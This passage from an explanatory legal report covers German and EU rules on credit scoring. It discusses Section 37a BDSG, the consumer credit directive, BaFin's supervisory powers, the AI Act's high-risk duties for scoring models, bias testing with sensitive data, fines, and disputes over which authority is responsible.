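A firm may also be able to avoid the list, because Section 37a leaves the exceptions for contracts and explicit consent untouched. The AfD parliamentary group predicted that applicants would consent to the use of more data in return for better terms. Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if it is freely given, so a bank that made it a condition of the loan would take a legal risk. A bank could also argue that its employees make the real decision, in which case Article 22 does not apply and the bank needs no exception. On that reading, whether the bank may use an address also depends on whether its employees review the decision enough.

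### Explanations and reviews of scores

Anyone who produces such a score must tell the person on request which of their data and which criteria went into it, which ones influenced it most and how they were weighted. The firm must also disclose who received the score. It has to keep this information for a year. SCHUFA had refused to give the woman in the 2023 case the inputs and weights, and section 37a contains no express exception for trade secrets.

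It must also explain how meaningful the score is. The Bundestag committee suggested comparing it with the scores of other parts of the population and stating a Gini coefficient, which measures how well a model ranks people. With a coefficient of 0.6, the model ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repaid above a randomly chosen one who defaulted 80% of the time (2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6). The coefficient describes the model as a whole, so a woman with an unusual career cannot learn from it whether her own score is reliable.

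People can contest a decision based on their score and have a human decide. The committee estimated about 20,000 such challenges a year, assuming 8 million requests for information, 5% of them with a negative result and 5% of those contested. It allowed 15 minutes per case, including obtaining the data and writing a reply, which is enough to correct a wrong entry but hardly enough to find out whether the model disadvantages a group.

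### The new consumer credit rules

Directive (EU) 2023/2225 required member states to pass laws implementing it by 20 November 2025 and to apply them by 20 November 2026. Germany passed its law about six months late but met the deadline for applying it. The rules cover instalment loans, overdrafts and, for the first time, most "buy now, pay later" offers. Mortgages largely follow separate rules.

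Article 6 of the directive forbids discrimination in the conditions for obtaining credit. Germany implemented this in Article 247a section 3 of the Introductory Act to the Civil Code (EGBGB). A lender may not disadvantage a consumer who lives legally in the EU because of nationality, residence or any ground in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Those grounds include sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability, age and property. Lenders may still offer different conditions if objective criteria justify them. Without this exception, the ban on disadvantage because of property would make credit checks impossible.

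For these loans, it no longer matters as much whether a contract counts as mass business under the AGG. If a bank refuses a woman an individually assessed instalment loan because of her sex, she can now rely on the EGBGB. She cannot rely on it for a mortgage, where the gap that Damar criticised remains. Unlike the AGG, the new ban does not define indirect discrimination or itself shift the burden of proof to the lender.

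Under Article 18 of the directive, a German lender must now establish that a customer is likely to repay before granting an ordinary consumer loan. Previously, it could lend if there were no serious doubts about repayment. The lender must base its assessment on relevant and accurate information about the customer's income, spending and other economic circumstances, and the amount of information must be proportionate to the loan. The Hamburg financial services research institute iff (2026) points out that the law does not define exactly which information a lender must request, so courts will have to decide case by case. The stricter standard protects people from debts they cannot pay, but it could also lead lenders to reject people they have little data on.

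Section 30(6) BDSG gives a broader right to human intervention than Article 22 because it applies whenever the assessment "includes" automated processing. A lender therefore cannot avoid it by having an employee sign the refusal. The applicant can demand a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing. She can also state her view and have the lender review the assessment and the decision, though none of these rights entitles her to the loan.

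### What BaFin enforces

Sections 505a and 505b of the German Civil Code require lenders to assess a borrower's creditworthiness. Section 18a of the Banking Act (KWG) imposes much the same duty on banks as a supervisory requirement, which BaFin oversees. Section 18a also contains the bans on using special categories of personal data and social network data, and banks must document the procedures and information on which they base their assessments. BaFin therefore does not have to prove discrimination before objecting to a bank's use of health data in its assessments.

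Because the ban on discrimination is not in section 18a, BaFin would have to rely on its argument that proper organisation under section 25a KWG includes obeying the law to enforce the ban against a bank. That argument now covers more cases, because sex discrimination in an ordinary consumer loan violates the EGBGB even where the AGG does not apply.

The law in the Bundesgesetzblatt also extends BaFin's supervision to companies without a banking licence that give consumers credit, such as retailers offering payment by instalments. BaFin can order measures against abuses that impair the proper conclusion of these credit contracts.

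### One refused online loan

Suppose a woman applies to an online bank for a €5,000 loan in December 2026. The bank buys a SCHUFA score, runs its own model and refuses her within seconds. She suspects a career break counted against her.

| What she can demand | From whom | Where she can complain |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt notice of the refusal, the information SCHUFA supplied and the categories of data used | Bank | Data protection authority responsible for the bank |
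| An explanation of the assessment and a human review | Bank | The same authority |
| The main criteria behind the score, their weights and its recipients | SCHUFA | Hesse's data protection commissioner |
| Correction of wrong data | SCHUFA, or the bank for its own records | The authority responsible for each |
| A proper creditworthiness assessment | Bank | BaFin |
| Equal treatment | Bank | Civil court, or a consumer conciliation body |

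She should start with the bank, which has to tell her about the human review without being asked. If SCHUFA's data contain a phone bill she disputed, she may have a simple case. Section 37a generally allows agencies to count an unpaid claim only if the debtor has acknowledged it, a court has confirmed it, or the debtor has not disputed it after two written reminders. If the career break lowered the bank's own estimate, the explanation should show that, but not whether the bank is justified in counting the break against her.

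BaFin can examine how the bank assesses its customers, but it acts in the public interest and will not award her damages or order the bank to lend to her. Consumer associations can sue over breaches of sections 30 and 37a BDSG, which may work better than separate complaints when a fault affects many applicants. If a data protection authority rejects her complaint, a court can review that decision in full, but this can take years. The woman in the SCHUFA case complained in October 2018, and her case was still before the Wiesbaden court when the CJEU ruled more than five years later.

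## What can BaFin enforce under the AI Act?

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems much as EU law regulates machines or toys. The developer must make sure a system meets certain requirements, and an authority checks afterwards. BaFin has been that authority for most of the financial sector since 29 July 2026. It cannot yet enforce the duties that matter most for credit scoring, because they apply only from 2 December 2027.

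### Which systems are high-risk

Most of the AI Act's duties concern high-risk systems, and Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Point 5(b) covers systems intended to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score, except systems for detecting financial fraud. Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing for natural persons in life and health insurance.

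Decisions about other financial products can be discriminatory just as easily, but those products are not on the list. For example, a system that quoted higher car insurance premiums to men with names like Muhammad Khan would not count as high-risk. The list also omits loans to companies. A recital excludes the models that banks and insurers use to calculate their regulatory capital, but a bank that uses the same model to decide on consumer loans should still have to treat it as high-risk.

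Developers of some Annex III systems can avoid the high-risk classification by showing that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. This exception does not cover systems that profile people, as credit scoring systems do. Authorities can also check whether a firm has classified its system correctly, according to the explanatory memorandum to the government's bill, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundestag, 2026).

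### Does logistic regression count as AI?

Article 3 of the AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. In guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission listed logistic regression among the established methods that fall outside this definition, although a logistic regression fitted to past loans seems to qualify, since software derives the weights from data and the model predicts repayment. The Commission reasoned that such models can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing.

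The passage may apply only to systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission treats supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as a typical AI technique. Fitting a model to loans labelled "repaid" or "defaulted" is supervised learning. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

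If the exclusion covers credit scoring, the most common scoring method falls outside the AI Act. A bank that followed BaFin's preference for simple models would then have no duty under the Act to examine its data for bias, even though a logistic regression can reject applicants from a whole district because of who lives there. The better reading is that the Act covers fitted scoring models, because point 5(b) would otherwise not apply to much of the scoring it describes. Still, a bank could cite the guidelines against an order from BaFin. BaFin would then have to rely on section 25a KWG, which applies to any kind of model.

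### What providers and deployers must do

The AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds its own scoring model is both. A bank that buys one is normally only the deployer, but it becomes the provider if it puts its own name on the system or modifies it substantially.

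Article 10 makes the provider responsible for data governance. The training, validation and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, which addresses the problem BaFin's staff described of a dataset without single women. The provider must also examine the data for biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and take measures against them.

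Article 10 goes further than section 19 AGG, which gives a woman no claim based on sex if a bank refuses her an individually assessed mortgage. The provider of the mortgage model must still check for sex bias, because equality between women and men is a fundamental right under the EU Charter. If the provider has not checked, BaFin could object without proving that the bank discriminated against anyone. But Article 10 does not specify a fairness metric or how large a gap must be before the provider has to correct it.

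Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its results and override them. The deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system. The banks that BaFin questioned in 2022 did not tell people when they used machine learning.

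Article 27 requires banks and insurers that deploy these systems to assess the impact on fundamental rights before first use. The assessment must describe how and how often the firm will use the system, which groups it may affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and what the firm will do if something goes wrong. The firm must report the results to the market surveillance authority, here BaFin, without waiting for a request. It can reuse parts of its data protection impact assessment, and the EU's AI Office is to provide a questionnaire. Both save work but also make it easier to submit standard answers.

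Article 86 gives people affected by a decision the right to have the deployer clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so it may add little for ordinary consumer loans. It could matter more to someone whose health insurer has charged a higher premium.

Providers of credit scoring systems assess their own compliance, without BaFin's approval, and then register the system in an EU database. Firms have no general duty to report their algorithms to BaFin, a longstanding problem that registration should reduce. Banks can meet most of the AI Act's quality management requirements by complying with the governance rules that already apply to them, so BaFin's existing expectations will continue to matter.

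### Testing for bias with sensitive data

Article 4a, which the EU added in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), allows firms to process special categories of data, such as ethnic origin or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The AI Act previously gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it to deployers and to other AI systems, so a car insurer can use it too.

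A firm may use sensitive data to correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, are insufficient. It must pseudonymise the sensitive data, restrict access, record why it needed them and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. It may not give other parties access, which could make joint tests by a bank and a credit agency difficult.

In the earlier district example, minority borrowers repaid at the same rate everywhere, 77%. Suppose the bank learned the origin of enough customers to compare 400 minority borrowers in the district with 400 elsewhere. The margin of error for the difference in their repayment rates would be about 6 percentage points (1.96 × √(2 × 0.77 × 0.23 / 400) = 0.058). The raw gap between the two areas was 9.1 points. If the bank found almost no difference among minority borrowers, that would be good evidence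 that the district was mostly a proxy for origin.

The bans on using such data in creditworthiness assessments should not prevent this test, but the data are hard to obtain. Article 4a does not oblige customers to state their origin, and those who volunteer it may differ from those who do not. A bank could estimate origin from names and addresses, but wrong guesses would make the comparison less accurate.

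Firms should be able to use Article 4a already, since recital 9 of the Omnibus ties it to the AI Act's date of application. But a bank that only deploys a system is not required to test it for bias.

### Why the main duties start in December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which took effect six days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The EU legislators said they did this because technical standards were late and countries had been late in naming their national authorities. Germany missed the deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming its own.

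The postponement covers the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for them and the duties of providers and deployers, so BaFin cannot yet have fined a bank under the high-risk rules for a biased scoring model. The right to an explanation, in Article 86, is in a different part of the AI Act. But it depends on a system being high-risk, so it probably has no effect on credit scoring until the classification applies.

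Older models may be exempt for longer. Under Article 111(2), the duties apply to systems already on the market or in service only if their design changes significantly after the cut-off date. According to recital 39 of the published Omnibus, this grace period also covers further units of the same type and model. A bank could thus put a new scoring model into service in November 2027 and keep using it without doing the fundamental rights assessment. Adding a new type of input would probably count as a significant change. It is less clear whether refitting the same model to newer loans would. If it would not, BaFin may have few credit models to check under the AI Act for some years.

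BaFin can already enforce the AI Act's prohibitions. Article 5 bans social scoring, in which a firm rates people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics and then treats them badly in an unrelated context, or worse than their behaviour justifies. A credit score based on missed payments is not social scoring, because it uses financial behaviour for a financial decision. A lender that lowered scores because of applicants' friendships or political posts could break the ban, whatever kind of AI model it used.

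### What BaFin can monitor and order

BaFin's mandate comes from the KI-MIG, the German law on market surveillance of AI and the main part of the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026). Section 2(3) lists 25 kinds of supervised firm, including banks, payment institutions and insurers. BaFin monitors the AI systems that these firms market, put into service or use, provided the systems are "in direct connection" with a regulated financial activity. This includes AI systems at the large banks that the European Central Bank supervises, because the AI Act gives the ECB no market surveillance tasks.

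BaFin can demand documents and data, inspect business premises without notice and test systems remotely. Under the AI Act, it can also obtain the training and test data of high-risk systems. With these data, it could check how a model treats different groups instead of having to rely on a list of inputs, as long as the data show who belongs to each group. If a system breaks the rules, BaFin can order the firm to correct it, or restrict or ban its use. It can also demand measures against a system that complies with the AI Act but endangers fundamental rights.

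A firm must obey such an order even while challenging it. Under section 11(7), objections and lawsuits do not suspend the order, as they normally would, or the penalties BaFin uses to enforce it. The government justified this in the Bundestag memorandum by citing public confidence in financial markets and similar rules in banking and insurance law. A court can still suspend an order on request.

In July 2026, BaFin's president, Mark Branson, and his colleague Jens Obermöller described BaFin's new task under the AI Act as monitoring rather than supervision. BaFin plans to run sample checks, which will include high-risk systems from December 2027. These checks can easily reveal a missing impact assessment, but they will reveal a biased model only if BaFin also compares the model's results. BaFin keeps its ordinary supervisory powers, so it can follow up a suspicious finding under the Banking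 Act.

Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates telecommunications and energy networks and is now Germany's main AI authority. It passes complaints about banks on to BaFin and tells the complainant that it has done so. A refused loan applicant therefore does not need to work out which authority is responsible, but the KI-MIG gives her no right to a new decision.

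### Who monitors a credit agency?

Credit agencies such as SCHUFA are not among the 25 kinds of firm. The entry that sounds closest, "data reporting services", covers companies that publish or report securities trades. Section 2(4) assigns other financial institutions to their financial supervisor, but credit agencies have none. They therefore fall to the Federal Network Agency, which under section 2(1) monitors everything the law does not assign to another authority.

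The explanatory memorandum supports this reading. It gives credit scoring as an example of AI directly connected with a financial activity, but only for the firms listed in section 2(3). It also describes the areas in Annex III as the Federal Network Agency's main field. A system therefore does not fall under BaFin's supervision merely because it is used for credit scoring.

A single loan decision can therefore involve two AI authorities. The Federal Network Agency monitors the credit agency's score, and BaFin monitors the bank's model that uses it. Hesse's data protection commissioner remains responsible for SCHUFA's use of personal data. The authorities may exchange trade secrets where strictly necessary, so BaFin could learn how a distortion in the bank's results arose. Under section 11(7), orders are immediately enforceable only if they come from BaFin or concern AI in certain radio equipment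 or medical devices. If the Federal Network Agency ordered a credit agency to stop using a biased score, the credit agency could normally keep using it during an appeal, unless the order specifically required immediate compliance.

BaFin's authority under the AI Act is less clear for retailers that let customers pay by instalments. BaFin now supervises their consumer credit, but the list in section 2(3) does not mention them. Section 2(4) might give BaFin authority over them if a retailer counts as a "financial institution", which is doubtful. The Federal Network Agency is responsible for insurance and mortgage brokers with a trade licence, because the final version in the Bundesgesetzblatt excludes them from section 2(4).

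### How large the fines can be

The AI Act sets the fines for most breaches, and section 15 KI-MIG adds national fines for duties that the Act's fine provisions don't cover, so the maximum fine depends heavily on which duty a firm breaches.

| Duty | Who must comply | Maximum fine | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to use prohibited practices, such as social scoring | Provider and deployer | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover | Already in force |
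| Examine data for bias (Article 10) | Provider | €15 million or 3% of turnover | 2 December 2027 |
| Design the system for human oversight (Article 14) | Provider | €15 million or 3% of turnover | 2 December 2027 |
| Assign competent people to oversee it (Article 26) | Deployer | €15 million or 3% of turnover | 2 December 2027 |
| Assess the impact on fundamental rights (Article 27) | Deployer | €50,000 | 2 December 2027 |
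| Explain the decision to the person affected (Article 86) | Deployer | €50,000 | Probably 2 December 2027 |

For larger firms, the higher of the two EU amounts applies. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million for failing to examine its data, but only up to €50,000 for failing to assess the effects on its customers. German law allows an authority to go above €50,000 to take away the profit from a breach, but a bank saves little by skipping an assessment. For a large bank, an order to stop using its scoring model would be a much greater threat.

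Section 17 exempts public bodies from fines. The wording does not make clear whether the exemption covers savings banks, which are public-law institutions but compete with private banks. BaFin could still issue orders to them.

### Disputes over BaFin's remit and independence

Banking associations wanted BaFin to monitor all AI in banks. In *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (Bundestag, 2026), the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, asked the government to delete the word "direct" from "direct connection". It argued that this limit left unclear whether BaFin would monitor systems for risk management and internal control, although the AI Act's recitals cite these areas as a reason for involving financial supervisors. It also feared that banks would constantly have to ask which of two authorities was responsible for a system.

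The government refused, replying that BaFin would otherwise need expertise far outside financial supervision, for example in recruitment, and that the AI Act itself requires a direct connection. It expected most cases to be clear and the few borderline ones to be resolved quickly. The dispute makes no difference for credit scoring, since both sides agreed that BaFin is responsible. It could matter for a system that decides which customers see an advertisement for a cheap loan. Such a system can exclude a group before anyone applies, and a bank could argue that advertising is only indirectly connected with lending.

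Katja Langenbucher, a law professor in Frankfurt, questioned BaFin's independence. Article 70 of the AI Act requires market surveillance authorities to act independently and impartially, but the Federal Ministry of Finance oversees BaFin and can review both the legality and the substance of its decisions. The KI-MIG expressly bars a special chamber at the Federal Network Agency from taking instructions, but has no such rule for BaFin. The government explains the chamber by pointing to stricter EU requirements for AI in areas such as policing and border control. That explains the difference but does not show that BaFin is independent enough for Article 70. The ministry also has an interest in Germany's success as a financial centre, so it would be sensible to bar it from instructing BaFin in individual AI cases.

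The government must evaluate the new system of authorities for the first time by the end of January 2028, when the high-risk duties will have applied for less than two months. A second evaluation, covering the system's effectiveness, is due by the end of July 2029.
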